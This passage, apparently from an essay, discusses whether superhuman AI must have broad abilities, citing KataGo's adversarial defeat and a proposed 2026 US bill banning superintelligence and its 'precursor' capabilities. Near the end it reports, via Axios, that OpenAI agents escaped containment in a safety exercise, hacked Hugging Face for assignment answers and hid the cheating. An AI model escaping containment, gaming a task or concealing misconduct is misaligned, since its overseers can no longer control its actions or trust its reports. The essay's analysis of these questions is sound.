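Without a breadth requirement, narrow tools such as calculators, chess programs and thermal cameras could all arguably be called superhuman, and the word would no longer distinguish anything important.

Breadth also helps predict whether a machine could replace people, because most jobs need several abilities and a serious weakness in one can spoil the whole result. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which needs a different ability and has to succeed. A person who succeeds at each stage 90% of the time completes the project about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A machine that succeeds 99% of the time at nine stages but 10% of the time at the last completes it only about 9% of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.1), even though its average success rate across the ten stages is slightly higher (90.1%). Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about the economy, where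 the tasks that still require humans would become bottlenecks.

A machine that competes against people must also have few weaknesses, because opponents look for them. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 out of 15 games. He used a strategy found with another computer program. He slowly surrounded a group of KataGo's stones while playing elsewhere on the board as a distraction. KataGo was superhuman against ordinary play but had a weakness that a person could exploit. A system with superhuman senses and poor planning would probably have many more such weaknesses.

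A machine could compensate for its weaknesses by working with other systems or people. The sensor platform could pass its findings to a frontier model, which would do the talking and planning, or rely on human staff for the parts it can't do. The combined system does have the breadth, so this doesn't refute the case for requiring it. But testing each component separately could mislead us about what the combination can do.

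### Why it might not be

Definitions based on human abilities also leave out abilities that humans lack. Hendrycks and colleagues give points for keeping a musical beat but none for finding a flaw inside a steel pipe, because people can do only the first without special equipment. This is reasonable for deciding whether a machine is at the human level, but less so for deciding whether it is above that level, since some of the most important things a superhuman system could do may not resemble any human ability.

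Requiring the full human range also delays the label. AI abilities improve at different rates, so by the time the slowest one reaches the human level, the others may be far beyond it. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. People who wait until the label applies before taking precautions may wait too long.

A system might become very powerful without having every ability on the list. One that can find a thousand ways to take control of a computer doesn't need to appreciate music or sketch quickly to do great damage. If it had every ability except sight and hearing, it would score at most 80% and would not meet the definition of AGI.

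Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, object on more philosophical grounds that real intelligence consists in forming new concepts, reconciling them through reasons and keeping a consistent identity over time. They think that a system that does many things without this "depth" is only imitating intelligence, and that breadth grows from depth. Even if they are right, this shows only that breadth isn't sufficient for intelligence. If breadth grows from depth, a system that remains narrow despite plenty of time and opportunity to learn probably lacks depth as well. Their argument therefore gives little support for calling a specialised machine superhuman in general intelligence.

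The objections about delay and danger are stronger, but they concern what people should watch for, not what "general" means. A narrow system can deserve as much caution as a general one. Calling a narrow system generally intelligent would make "general" less informative, and it wouldn't make anyone safer as long as the rules for dangerous systems don't depend on that word alone.

### How a proposed law defines superintelligence

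In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. A summary they released before the text of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

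The wording then seems to have narrowed. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the system must do so across domains. The earlier wording would have covered what most researchers call AGI, because a system only had to match people.

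Both versions also cover any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This part of the definition doesn't mention breadth, so it avoids the objection that a dangerous system could be excluded because of gaps in its abilities.

The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics. These "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article that opposes the bill. The bill lists six, and any one of them would make a system illegal. They include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

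On a plain reading of this reported wording, the four systems would fare as follows:

| System | Superintelligence, early summary | Superintelligence, bill as unveiled | Precursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor platform | No | No | Only if learning counts as modifying its own functions |
| Android with magnetic sense | Yes | Probably not | Yes, because average people can deceive others |
| Fast learner, untrained | Perhaps, if training is an easy modification | No | Probably, if learning counts as modifying its own functions |
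| Frontier model | Probably | Disputed | Yes, by the sponsors' description |

Reason bases its case about current models on the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. This recent incident also supports Reason's case, since it involved two of the listed characteristics, hacking and deception.

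The bill names superintelligence as its target, but its precursor list would affect far more systems, including some that already exist. The list would cover the android because of an ability that nearly every adult has, and the magnetic sense would make no difference. The sensor platform would probably remain legal, even if it could use its radio sense to follow people through the walls of their homes.
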